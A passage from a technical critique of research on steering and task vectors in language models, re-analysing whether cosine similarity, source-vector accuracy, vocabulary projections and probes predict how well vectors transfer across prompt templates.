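| Reverse word | -0.03 | -0.07 | 0.14 | -0.20 | -0.15 |
| Opposite sentiment | 0.04 | 0.08 | -0.03 | -0.08 | 0.30 |
| All tasks pooled | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | -0.20 | -0.19 |
| Mean squared correlation within tasks | 5.3% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 5.8% |

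Simpson's paradox still appears on Mistral Instruct, where the pooled correlation is -0.19 but the correlation within nine of the 12 tasks is positive. Nadaf attributes this to easy tasks having both high cosines and high accuracy, while hard tasks have varied cosines and low accuracy. That pattern alone would make the pooled correlation more positive, so it doesn't explain the negative value. The pooled correlation can be negative here only if tasks with higher average cosines tend to have lower average accuracy.

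To separate the effect of cosine from differences between tasks, Nadaf fits a regression with two predictors:

$$\text{accuracy}_{A \to B} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{task mean} + \beta_2 \cdot \cos(v_A, v_B)$$

The task mean is the task's average cross-template accuracy. It alone explains 40% to 59% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model ($R^2$ of 0.402 to 0.585). Adding cosine raises $R^2$ by at most 0.011. The cosine slope $\beta_2$ is largest on Llama Instruct, at 0.235, so an increase in cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 goes with an increase in accuracy of about 0.09. On Gemma Base, the slope is practically zero.

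The task mean is a statistical control here. It could not replace cosine for predicting transfer on a new task, because calculating it requires measuring transfer first.

### What the regression can hide

Nadaf's regression fits one slope for all 12 tasks, so the paper's conclusion that cosine adds "essentially nothing" to predicting transfer once you know the task is too strong. If high cosine perfectly predicted success on six tasks and failure on the other six, the common slope and the gain in $R^2$ could both be zero.

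The correlations in the table differ in sign. For object colours on Mistral Instruct, r is 0.589, so cosine accounts for 35% of the variation in accuracy. For first letters on Llama Base, r is -0.348. If accuracy varies about equally within every task, giving each task its own slope would raise the contribution of cosine from the published 0.009 to roughly 0.03 on Llama Base, and from the published 0.002 to roughly 0.02 on Mistral Instruct. Both contributions would still be small.

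Some of what remains may be chance. Even unrelated quantities have squared correlations above zero in a finite sample. With 20 independent observations per task, their average squared correlation would be 5.3%, the same as on Llama Base. The analysis has many more than 20 rows, but they are not independent.

The correlations' signs are more consistent across models than expected by chance. Antonyms, past tense and capitalisation have positive correlations on all five models. If each sign were a coin flip, fewer than one task in 12 would be expected to do so. Cosine may therefore be weakly predictive for some tasks, although the five models are not independent tests, since they share templates and include two pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions.

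The strongest negative correlation, -0.51 for hypernyms on Llama Base, is probably misleading. Nadaf dismisses it as noise because the vectors barely work. But hypernyms also have a correlation of -0.46 on Mistral Base, where in-template accuracy averages 0.315 and the task passes Nadaf's threshold. Another explanation for Llama is that only the vector from "hypernym({X}) =" works reasonably well. If it points away from the seven weaker vectors, the pairs with low cosines will include most of the successes. This would repeat the pilot's mistake of mixing working vectors with broken ones, but within a single task.

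#### Pooling across layers

The analysis pools data across template pairs and layers. The correlations use 10,752 rows each for Llama and Mistral (672 pairs at 16 layers) and 14,112 rows for Gemma (672 pairs at 21 layers).

Accuracy depends heavily on the layer, and cosines may too. The four-pair example would work the same way if the working task were an early layer where steering succeeds and the failing task were a late layer where it fails. Cosine would predict transfer perfectly within each layer, but the pooled correlation would still be -0.74. Someone who steers at one layer needs to know the relationship at that layer, which the pooled correlation could hide.

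Only the pilot reports correlations separately for each layer. Across its 48 combinations of task and layer, Nadaf reports nine significant positive correlations and one significant negative correlation. Chance alone would produce about one of each if the tests were independent. The nine positive results are the best hint so far that cosine has some predictive value at a fixed layer, though Nadaf takes the 38 non-significant results as a sign that the relationship disappears. The results come from a pilot in which two of the three tasks failed, reported in the unreviewed post, and the 12-task paper gives no breakdown by layer to check them against.

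#### Counting dissociations

Nadaf also counts "dissociations", which are pairs with a cosine above 0.80 and a cross-template accuracy below 0.40. For Llama Base, the table lists 6,657 dissociations but only 4,470 pairs with a cosine above 0.80. That is impossible if both columns count the same thing, and the same problem occurs for three other models.

The likely explanation is that the table counts each pair A and B once but counts failures from A to B and from B to A separately, since each published rate equals the number of dissociations divided by twice the number of high-cosine pairs. The counts are too unclear to confirm this. If it is right, between 59% and 90% of pairs have a cosine above 0.80, depending on the model. Cosines would then vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, and the study would provide little evidence about what happens when they are low.

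Under this definition, a pair can count as a dissociation without any loss in transfer. Synonym vectors on Llama Base average less than 0.40 on their own templates, so most of their pairs would fall below the 0.40 limit even if the vectors worked equally well on every template. The dissociation cases also include layers where steering doesn't work under any template.

### Vector length and principal components

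The length of the source vector predicts cross-template accuracy even less well than its direction does. The correlation is between -0.09 and -0.01 on five of the six models and 0.13 on Mistral Instruct. Length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in accuracy on Mistral, though Nadaf takes the positive correlation as a sign that steering depends more on magnitude in that model. A weak correlation is also expected in this study because Nadaf reports accuracy at the best strength, which removes most of the advantage a longer vector could have.

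Principal component analysis (PCA) of a task's eight template vectors finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component, and the share of the total variance along it. Nadaf interprets a high share as a sign that the templates have a common direction. Reversing words has the highest share, 0.80 on average over the six models, yet its in-template accuracy is only 0.03 to 0.39. Antonyms come next at 0.72, with accuracies of 0.74 to 0.88. Object colours have one of the lowest shares, 0.42, but their accuracies are still 0.36 to 0.72.

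These figures show that the share doesn't predict how well vectors work, but it may not measure how much they agree either. PCA normally subtracts the average vector before finding the direction of greatest variation, which removes what the eight vectors have in common. Suppose the eight vectors share a part of length 10, and each also has its own part of length 1, at right angles to the shared part and to the other vectors' own parts. Any two of them then have a cosine of 0.99. But subtracting the average leaves only their small differences, spread evenly over seven directions, so the first component's share is just 14%.

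The pilot's numbers imply that it subtracted the average. Nadaf reports a mean cosine of 0.603 for the base model and a first component that explains 40% of the variance on average. Without subtraction, the first component of eight equal-length vectors with that mean cosine would explain at least 65%. If the 12-task study used the same procedure, the 0.80 for reversed words means that the templates differ mainly along one line, perhaps because one vector is an outlier. It is little evidence of whether they share a direction.

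### Agreement among training examples

Another cosine-based measure does predict steering success. In the workshop paper *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested mean-difference vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and opinions, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

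They built each vector from 250 questions. For each question $i$, they recorded the activation with the answer that matched the behaviour and the activation with the other answer, and took the difference $\Delta_i$. The steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences. Their measure, directional agreement, is the average cosine between the individual differences and the vector:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_i, s)$$

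The test used 500 other questions and measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the matching answer. Agreement averaged 0.48 for the six behaviours that were easiest to steer and 0.19 for the six hardest. Across all 36 behaviours, the rank correlation between agreement and the size of the shift was 0.76. Agreement also had a correlation of -0.78 with the share of questions on which steering pushed the model the wrong way, a share that ranged from 3% to 50%.

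A related result can be calculated from lengths alone. In Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the workshop paper, the individual differences are about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest behaviours and more than four times as long for the hardest. Differences that point in various directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the vector shorter. In fact, the length of the vector divided by the average length of the differences,

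$$\frac{\lVert s \rVert}{\operatorname{mean} \lVert \Delta_i \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \cos(\Delta_i, s)}{\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert},$$

is the same agreement measure with more weight on longer differences. Ratios of two and four correspond to agreements of 0.5 and 0.25, close to the values that Braun and colleagues measured directly.

#### Why this does not contradict Nadaf

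Agreement compares examples within one kind of prompt, while Nadaf compares the averages from two templates. Fifteen antonym examples in "The opposite of {X} is" could produce almost identical differences, and so could 15 in "antonym({X}) =", even if the two resulting vectors were at right angles. Agreement can also be measured without the target template.

The two studies also compare different things. Braun and colleagues examine why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Nadaf uses a regression that removes differences between tasks to examine which pairs of templates work better within a task. A measure can therefore predict one kind of difference without predicting the other.

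Braun and colleagues' comparison of prompts for the same behaviour is closer to the question of transfer. They extracted vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they contained an instruction, five demonstrations or the answer itself, and tested all of them on the same plain questions. The average cosine between two kinds ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, and similarity was a poor guide to effectiveness:

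| Two kinds of source prompt | Cosine | Average shift with each |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only; instruction and demonstrations | 0.12 | 1.30 and 0.99 |
| Answer and instruction; all three | 0.86 | 1.05 and 0.58 |

Each shift is the change in the difference between the two answers' scores. The vectors with a cosine of 0.12 had more similar effects than those with a cosine of 0.86. Braun and colleagues describe all seven kinds as performing similarly, although the strongest kind shifts the model more than twice as far as the weakest.

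Agreement is no better a predictor across these prompts. Braun finds that when the prompt has an instruction but no answer, 10 examples give nearly the same vector as 500, which implies very high agreement. Yet these instruction-only vectors shift the model by 0.91 on average, less than the 1.30 from prompts with only the answer, whose vectors need many more examples to stabilize.

One likely reason is that every example in the instruction condition contains the same pair of instructions, one for the behaviour and one against it. Their wording adds the same component to every difference, which raises agreement whether or not that component helps to steer. The format part plays this role in the two-part example. The problem could be worse for task vectors, because demonstrations change the layout of every prompt in the same way. High agreement among Nadaf's examples might then mean little.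 Braun and colleagues expect their results to extend to Todd and colleagues' task vectors but did not test this.

### Geometric measures that remain untested

Nadaf does not report agreement within the source template, which is the obvious measure to add because it requires only the activations behind each vector. To reduce the influence of the prompt's layout, one could first subtract the average vector of several other tasks with similar formats. If agreement then predicted which source templates transfer well, that would support a geometric explanation, even though cosines between templates don't.

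Separability is another candidate predictor. Braun and colleagues measure it by projecting the activations for matching and non-matching answers onto the steering direction, then dividing the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within each group. They find that behaviours with clearer separation are easier to steer. For task vectors, the two groups would be prompts with and without demonstrations, which may be easy to separate just because they differ in length. Prompts with demonstrations of another task would be a better comparison group.

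The cosine between templates also needs a benchmark. Extracting a vector again from another 15 inputs would give a slightly different result even under the same template. If individual differences have equal length and an average pairwise cosine of $\rho$, two vectors computed from separate samples of $n$ inputs have an expected cosine of about

$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Braun and colleagues' easiest behaviours have an agreement of 0.48, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.23. At that $\rho$, two vectors for the *same* behaviour and prompt, each computed from a different sample of 15 inputs, would have a cosine of only about 0.8. For the hardest behaviours, the cosine would be about 0.35. Task vectors may be more stable, but without measuring this same-prompt cosine, it's hard to tell whether a cosine of 0.7 between two templates reflects the templates or the sample of words.

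A better measure might also give more weight to the directions that the model uses. With a matrix $M$ that encodes these weights, the cosine becomes

$$\cos_M(u, v) = \frac{u^\top M v}{\sqrt{u^\top M u}\,\sqrt{v^\top M v}}$$

In the two-part example, a matrix that ignores format would give a similarity of 1 between the two antonym vectors and 0 between the antonym and synonym vectors. Nadaf discusses the causal inner product, a weighted comparison of this kind studied by Park and colleagues, but uses the ordinary cosine in the analysis. A more direct approach is to add the vectors from A and B separately to the same prompts in template B and compare the changes they cause a few layers later. This requires running the steered model, but it doesn't require the right answers.

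Nadaf correlates the ordinary cosine between A's and B's vectors with the accuracy of A's vector on template B, which also depends on how easy B is to steer. Cosine measures whether A's vector can replace B's, so a fairer test would use it to predict the difference between the two vectors' accuracies on B at the same layer. Nadaf's runs already include both accuracies, so this test needs no new experiments.

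## Source-vector quality and what the model can already do

A vector's accuracy on its own template predicts its accuracy on other templates far better than cosine similarity does. Nadaf reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between the two accuracies on the six models, and concludes that failures to transfer usually come from a weak source vector rather than a mismatch between the two templates.

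This is sound practical advice but a much weaker explanation. Both accuracies come from the same vector, model and task, so anything that makes the task easy raises both.

### How much source templates differ

The choice of source template matters a lot. These are the lowest and highest in-template accuracies for the nine tasks that pass Nadaf's threshold on Llama-3.1-8B Base.

| Task | Weakest source template | Accuracy | Strongest source template | Accuracy |
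|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | {X} has the opposite meaning of | 0.10 | Given the word {X}, the antonym is | 0.92 |
| Plural | {X} in plural form is | 0.16 | The plural of {X} is (and five others) | 1.00 |
| Capital city | {X}'s capital city is | 0.22 | country_capital: {X} → | 0.88 |
| Capitalise | {X} in uppercase is | 0.00 | The uppercase version of {X} is | 0.90 |
| Synonym | synonym({X}) = | 0.04 | Another word for {X} is | 0.60 |
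| English to Spanish | translate_es({X}) = | 0.56 | The Spanish word for {X} is | 0.94 |
| Past tense | past_tense({X}) = | 0.62 | The past tense of {X} is (and two others) | 1.00 |
| Object colour | color({X}) = | 0.28 | A {X} is typically colored | 0.48 |
| First letter | What is the first letter of {X}? | 0.28 | first_char({X}) = | 0.46 |

Nadaf leaves open what makes a template a good source, but in eight of the nine tasks, the weakest template either starts with the input word or looks like a function call. Only five templates for these tasks start with the input, and four of them are the worst for their task. One possible reason is that the model reads from left to right, so it processes an input such as "clean" before it reaches the words that ask for its opposite. This would not explain the function calls, which name the task first and do best on first letters. The pattern comes from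 a single model, and nobody has tested it on new templates.

Some vectors may also be weak because 15 inputs are too few. Braun found that vectors for easy-to-steer behaviours reached their final direction with fewer examples. If some of Nadaf's templates need more than 15 inputs to produce a stable vector, extracting from 100 should improve those templates' vectors the most.

### Splitting accuracy into source, target and remainder

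The accuracy of 0.10 for "{X} has the opposite meaning of" could be low because the vector is weak or because the template is hard to steer with any vector. Testing the vector on its own template can't separate these causes, and neither can Nadaf's averages. The 56 antonym pairs average 0.744. If seven of them scored 0.10, the other 49 would average 0.84, whether those seven were this vector on the other templates or the other vectors on this template.

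The full matrix of results for a task can separate the causes. It allows one to write the accuracy of the vector from template A on template B as a sum of four parts:

$$a_{A \to B} = \mu + s_A + t_B + r_{AB}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over the whole matrix. The source effect $s_A$ is how far A's vector averages above or below $\mu$ across all targets, and the target effect $t_B$ is how far template B averages above or below $\mu$ across all vectors. The remainder $r_{AB}$ is what is left, and it is the only term that measures whether A and B suit each other.

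The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

| Source of the vector | On template 1 | On template 2 | On template 3 | On template 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Template 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Template 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Template 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

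The vector from template 1 has a source effect of 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20, and template 3 has a target effect of 0.55 − 0.60 = -0.05. Adding both effects to the average of 0.60 gives a predicted accuracy of 0.75. The actual accuracy is 0.70, so the remainder is -0.05. The vector from template 4 has a predicted accuracy of 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 on template 3 and an actual accuracy of 0.30, so its remainder is +0.05. Relative to its predicted accuracy, the vector from template 4 therefore does better on template 3 than the vector from template 1 does, even though its actual accuracy is much lower.

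The remainders in this matrix are all +0.05 within the pair of templates 1 and 2 and within the pair of templates 3 and 4, and all -0.05 between the pairs. Source effects account for 79% of the variation in the matrix, target effects for 15% and the remainder for 6%. A vector's in-template accuracy correlates at 0.97 with its average accuracy on the other three templates. A correlation as high as Nadaf's can therefore occur alongside a regular pattern of matches and mismatches between templates.

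If only source quality mattered, every row would be constant. If only compatibility mattered, all rows and columns would have the same average, and accuracy would depend entirely on the pairing. Here are invented examples of both:

| Source of the vector | Only source quality: on 1, 2, 3, 4 | Only compatibility: on 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.35, 0.35 |
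| Template 2 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.35, 0.35 |
| Template 3 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.85, 0.85 |
| Template 4 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.85, 0.85 |

In the first case, in-template accuracy predicts transfer perfectly. In the second, it predicts nothing, because every vector scores 0.85 on its own template.

Under this split, any drop from average in-template accuracy to average cross-template accuracy must come from the remainder. Each template is the source equally often in both averages, and likewise the target, so source and target effects cancel out. Nadaf's average drop is 0.02 to 0.06, so the advantage of using a vector in its own template is usually small.

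English-to-Spanish vectors on Llama Base are an exception, with a drop of 0.18. Nadaf attributes the drop to a few weak source vectors, but a vector that is equally weak on every template lowers the same-template and cross-template averages by the same amount. Even if the two weakest vectors scored zero on every other template and the other six lost nothing, the drop would be only 0.16. Most of these vectors probably work better on their own template. If Nadaf chose the layer and strength on the source template, that choice may account for some of the advantage.

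With 50 test items, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.60 is larger than any remainder in the invented matrix, so only a remainder that reappears with different test words is evidence of compatibility. The sum fits poorly near 0 and 1 because accuracy can't go below 0 or above 1. A logistic model of right and wrong answers would handle this better.

### What may inflate the correlation

Pooling tasks can distort this correlation, as it did with cosine. Past-tense vectors do well on most templates and synonym vectors do badly on most. This difference between tasks is enough to produce a positive correlation, even if the stronger past-tense vectors transfer no better than the weaker ones.

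Nadaf's published accuracies show how large this effect could be. If in-template accuracy were unrelated to transfer within each task, the overall correlation could still reach

$$r_{\max} = r_{\text{between}} \times \sqrt{\text{share of variance in in-template accuracy that lies between tasks}}$$

On Llama Base, the task averages for in-template and cross-template accuracy correlate at 0.96 across the nine tasks that pass the threshold. Differences between these tasks make up 55% of the variance in in-template accuracy, so on their own they could produce an overall correlation of at most 0.71. Adding the three failing tasks raises the share to 75% and the maximum to about 0.85, assuming their vectors do as badly on other templates as on their own. Nadaf reports a correlation of 0.87 for this model without specifying which tasks it covers. If it covers all 12, differences between tasks could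 explain nearly all of it.

Correlations within each task would be more informative. They could even be negative if templates differed only in how easy they are as targets, because vectors from easy templates would have to work on harder ones, and vice versa.

The number of observations is also unclear. For four models, the number of "pairs analyzed" beside the correlation is identical to Nadaf's count of dissociations (cases of high cosine but low transfer) for working tasks: 4,616 for Llama Base, 6,099 for Gemma Base, 4,044 for Mistral Base and 4,417 for Mistral Instruct. Llama Instruct and Gemma Instruct are both listed with 5,352 pairs, although Nadaf studied 16 layers of one model and 21 of the other.

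The most likely explanation is a mistake in the column of counts, which would not affect the correlations. But if Nadaf calculated the correlations only on cases of low transfer, they don't show what distinguishes successful transfer from failure. Checking this requires the raw results.

### What the model can already do

Steering may work best on tasks that the model can almost do unaided. Across the 12 tasks, Nadaf reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between zero-shot accuracy and in-template accuracy, and concludes that vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones. Recalculating from the published accuracies gives a slightly lower range, 0.71 to 0.86. The largest discrepancy is on Mistral Instruct, where the correlation drops from the published 0.81 to 0.71.

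The correlation is partly built in, since a vector with no effect would leave accuracy unchanged and produce a correlation of exactly 1. The *improvement* from steering correlates only weakly with zero-shot accuracy, between -0.25 and 0.36 on the six models. Tasks with high zero-shot accuracy have less room to improve, which lowers these correlations, but the results still give little support to the idea that steering helps most on tasks the model already does well.

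Accuracy with five demonstrations is a better predictor. The table shows how strongly three quantities correlate with in-template accuracy across tasks. The first two columns are recalculated from Nadaf's accuracies, and the third gives Nadaf's own figures for how much steering changes later layers.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Five-shot accuracy | Change in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Base | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
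| Llama Instruct | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma Base | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Gemma Instruct | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Base | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

On every model, five-shot accuracy is a better predictor of vector accuracy than zero-shot accuracy. On antonyms, for example, Mistral Base gets 2% right with no demonstrations and 68% with five, and its vectors reach 74%. The pattern also holds for hypernyms, the task with the largest difference between models. Llama Base fails with both demonstrations and vectors, while Gemma Base reaches 92% with demonstrations and 90.2% with vectors. This makes sense because the vectors come from prompts with demonstrations, so a model that can't use the demonstrations produces vectors with little information about the task.

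These correlations are across tasks, so they don't explain why one antonym template is a better source than another. Five-shot accuracy in each template might explain it, but Nadaf reports only one baseline per task.

#### Instruction tuning

Instruction-tuned models are easier to steer than base models in Nadaf's experiments. Their in-template accuracy is higher by an average of 0.21 for Llama, 0.09 for Gemma and 0.07 for Mistral, and it is higher in 34 of the 36 combinations of task and model family. The largest difference is on the first-letter task with Llama, where accuracy is 0.357 for the base model and 0.777 for the instruction-tuned one.

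Better performance with demonstrations doesn't explain this, because average five-shot accuracy rises by only 0.08 on Llama and falls slightly on Gemma and Mistral. Perhaps instruction tuning makes it easier for a vector to trigger an ability that the base model already has. Instruction tuning mostly raises the average of the whole matrix. It has less effect on the drop between in-template and cross-template accuracy, which shrinks by 0.004 to 0.017.

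Da Silva and colleagues found that head-sum vectors worked better on average in post-trained models, including instruction-tuned ones, especially where the base model did poorly. But the method of Hendel and colleagues, which overwrites an activation instead of adding to it, worked worse after post-training, so the benefit may depend on how one extracts and applies the vector.

### How strongly the vector changes later layers

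Nadaf also measures a vector's effect inside the model. The method projects the residual stream at each later layer onto the vocabulary and checks how often the right answer is among the ten highest-scoring tokens, with and without steering. The largest increase from steering, at any layer and under any template, correlates with in-template accuracy at 0.52 to 0.88.

Each correlation covers only nine to 12 tasks. Nadaf describes all six as significant at the 5% level, but the p-value for Gemma Instruct is 0.08. The paper also presents the result as evidence that the size of the change matters more for transfer than the similarity of the vectors, but the calculation uses in-template accuracy, which doesn't measure transfer. The calculation also compares different tasks, while the cosine correlations Nadaf contrasts it with compare pairs of templates within a task.

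Even a strong correlation with transfer would be of limited use, because measuring the change requires running the steered model on test prompts with known answers, and anyone who can do that can count the right answers instead. The measure is also very close to accuracy, since vocabulary projection at the final layer gives the model's actual scores for the next token.

The measure can still miss successful steering. The best capital-city vector on Llama Base reaches 0.88, but the right answer is among the top ten tokens for at most 7.8% of prompts at any later layer. Nadaf attributes such cases to a difference between model families in how vectors act. But if the final layer is among those checked, the model must usually begin its response with a different token from the one measured, perhaps "the".

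### Differences between datasets and models

An earlier study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), found a similar relationship for an assistant's behaviours and opinions. It used 40 datasets of two-choice questions and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. It mostly extracted vectors from a plain prompt and then added instructions for or against the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." The outcome, steerability, is how steeply the model's preference for the matching answer rises with the vector's strength.

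Steerability under the original prompt and under the changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. As in Nadaf's study, differences between datasets may account for much of this. The paper also defines a measure that adjusts for how easy the target is to steer:

$$\text{relative steerability} = \frac{\text{steerability of A's vector on B}}{\text{steerability of B's vector on B}}$$

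A value of 1 means A's vector works as well on B as B's own vector does. The measure largely removes the target effect, but it still depends on the quality of both vectors, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean A and B are incompatible.

In that study, vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which can be measured without any steering. The rank correlation between the difference in unsteered behaviour and relative steerability was -0.26 on Llama and -0.46 on Qwen. The difference in behaviour correlated much more strongly with the cosine between the two vectors, at -0.63 on Llama and -0.86 on Qwen. Similar behaviour therefore predicted similar vectors much more reliably than it predicted successful transfer, which fits the weak link between cosine and transfer in Nadaf's data.

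The same datasets also tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompt and 0.59 under the changed ones. The paper concludes that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model.

Da Silva and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. The table shows how often a vector recovered at least a given share of a model's five-shot accuracy, across all their combinations of model and task.

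| Share of five-shot accuracy recovered | Head-sum vector, default settings | Head-sum vector, best settings | Overwritten activation, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Even with the best settings, head-sum vectors recovered less than half of the five-shot accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations. Dividing by five-shot accuracy already adjusts for how well each model does the task from demonstrations, so five-shot accuracy can't fully explain these failures.

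The two findings are compatible, though, because models can rank tasks in the same order and still differ in how well steering works overall. The studies also use different kinds of vector, and this can change which tasks look easy. Translation from English into other languages was hard to steer in many of Da Silva and colleagues' models, while Nadaf's English-to-Spanish vectors reach 0.80 to 0.91 on all six models tested.

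Da Silva and colleagues compared models by number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size, context length and several other design choices, but found no clear pattern in which ones respond to overwritten activations. The seven models with at least 13 billion parameters all responded reasonably well, but seven are too few to show that size is the reason.

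## Token statistics as an explanation

A source vector's accuracy predicts transfer but doesn't show what the vector contains. The vector may carry less of the task than its accuracy suggests and work through simple facts about words. "Token statistics" can mean any of four hypotheses, which predict different results for transfer from template A to template B.

| Hypothesis | Claim | What it could explain |
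|---|---|---|
| Answer promotion | The vector raises the scores of the task's answers under any template | Why some target templates are easier than others |
| Demonstration words | The vector depends on which words the demonstrations contain | Why some source vectors are better than others |
| Training frequency | Vectors transfer better for word pairs that often occur together in training text | Why some tasks transfer better than others |
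| Shared wording | Vectors transfer better when A and B share words or a final token | Why A suits one target better than another |

### Answer promotion

A task vector could work by raising the scores of all capital cities equally. Steering adds the same vector for every query, so the vector alone can't select "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, but the model may already rank the right capital above the others. After "The capital of France is", for example, a model might rank "a" and "located" above "Paris", but "Paris" above every other capital. Raising the scores of all capitals enough would then put "Paris" first. This could work under any template that names the task, as all of Nadaf's do, and the results would look like excellent transfer.

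Vocabulary projection shows whether a vector promotes answers directly. Nadaf projected the mean-difference vectors and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were correct answers to any item in the task. The average share ranges from 0.003 on Llama Instruct to 0.035 on Mistral Instruct, which is fewer than two tokens in 50. The share is near zero even for tasks on which steering exceeds 0.90. On Llama Base, the top tokens for past tense include "deo", "aber" and "aday", and those for antonyms include "nts", "ible" and "ward".

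These shares are still above chance. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so for a task with 90 different answers, randomly selected tokens would have an expected share of 0.0007. The Llama averages are about five times that. Gemma's vocabulary is twice as large, and its averages are at least 40 times chance. Some direct promotion probably occurs, then, but it looks far too weak to explain the steering.

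The first-letter task is a partial exception because its vector seems to promote the right kind of answer. On Llama Base, about 82% of the vector's top 50 tokens are single characters, but most are not the right letters. The 86 inputs should together start with most letters of the alphabet, so the promoted characters may be in the wrong case or from outside the English alphabet.

#### What the projections rule out

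If steering adds $\alpha v$ at layer $\ell$, the change in the residual stream at the final layer $L$ has two parts:

$$h'_L - h_L = \underbrace{\alpha v}_{\text{the vector itself}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (w'_k - w_k)}_{\text{changes in what later layers write}}$$

Here $w_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the stream without steering, and $w'_k$ is what it adds with steering. Projecting $v$ onto the vocabulary measures only the direct effect of $v$. If the projection contains few answer tokens, the vector does not promote the answers directly, but it may still cause later layers to promote them.

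Other results suggest that this is what happens. Head-sum vectors become less effective when added at late layers, where little computation remains. Nadaf's vectors also work best at early layers. On Llama Base, the best layer averages 6.5 of 32 for capital cities and 11 for antonyms. In the unsteered models, vocabulary projection typically reveals the right answer only from layer 22 onwards, if at all. Where both layers exist, the median gap between the best steering layer and the first layer with a readable answer is 12 layers.

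The most direct evidence comes from Mistral Instruct, whose vectors contain few answer tokens. Steering on object colours still raises the share of prompts with the right answer among the top ten tokens from 1.2% to 91.8% at the most responsive layer and template. Later layers must have added most of that information. On Llama and Gemma, the same measure barely changes for several tasks on which steering works.

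One objection is that early layers may encode answers in a form the output matrix can't decode. To make earlier activations resemble final ones, Nadaf therefore trained a correction for each layer, with a separate scale and offset for each dimension. This raised the average share of correct answers only from 0.018 to 0.023. But the correction can't rotate activations, so it would miss answers encoded along different combinations of dimensions.

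Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode "computational instructions" rather than answers. The projections support only the claim that the vectors don't encode answers. If a vector causes later layers to raise the scores of all capital cities, it still promotes answers, though indirectly.

#### Why head-sum vectors look different

Todd and colleagues found that their vectors often promote a task's answers, such as Moscow and Paris for the capital-city task. Their method may explain the difference, because the selected heads attend mostly to the demonstrated answers and could copy information about those words into the vector.

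Even then, the promoted tokens don't account for the whole effect. Todd and colleagues built new vectors that gave the original's top 100 tokens the same scores, but these usually failed to induce the task. *AlgoTrace* (2025) repeats the test with vectors for elementary steps of reasoning. The reconstructed vectors almost always had a smaller effect than the originals, although for at least one vector the top tokens seemed to be enough.

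The promoted tokens can also name the task instead of answering it. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) passed an antonym vector through the layer after the insertion point, then through the model's last layer, before reading off the tokens. The top five included "opposite" and "opponent". After further training of the vectors, "opposite" ranked first for antonyms, and "plural" was among the top tokens for plurals. Two layers of processing can therefore be enough to make a vector readable.

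#### How a small answer set imitates knowledge

When a task has few possible answers, a method can seem to detect task knowledge when it has only identified the list of answers. Nadaf's probe, which reads answers from the unsteered model's activations, is an example. Nadaf trained the probe on 80% of each task's inputs, tested it on the rest, and counted a success if the right answer was among its top ten predictions.

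For object colours, the probe succeeded on 82% to 88% of test prompts across the six models. Nadaf then trained a control probe on the same activations after assigning each object a random colour. The control had no real relationship to learn, but it succeeded on 88% to 99% of prompts and did better than the real probe on every model. The task has only about eight colours, so ten guesses can cover all of them without using the object.

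The control probably beat the real probe because of rare colours. About 17 of the 85 objects were in the test set, and the real probe's most common score, 0.882, equals 15 out of 17. The other two objects may have had colours that were missing from the training set. Random assignment spreads the colours more evenly, so such gaps are less likely. On category words, however, the real probe reached 93% on Gemma Base and the control only 20%, so the real probe had found information specific to each input.

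The same problem could affect steering. If a vector made the model always name the most common colour, its accuracy under every template would equal that colour's share of the test set. Object-colour vectors on Llama Base do work as well on other templates as on their own. Nadaf does not report how common each colour is, so it is unclear how much of the vectors' accuracy depends on the model using the object.

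#### A test with equal answer sets

Comparing two tasks with the same answers but different mappings, such as "the month after" and "the month before", would settle the question. One can extract a vector for each task under template A and add each separately to the same prompts under template B. If the vectors only raise the scores of months, directly or through later layers, they should have the same effect. If each vector produces its own task's mapping, the vectors carry more than the answer set.

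The target templates should include one that doesn't name the task, such as "{X} →", because "The month after {X} is" already specifies which month to choose.

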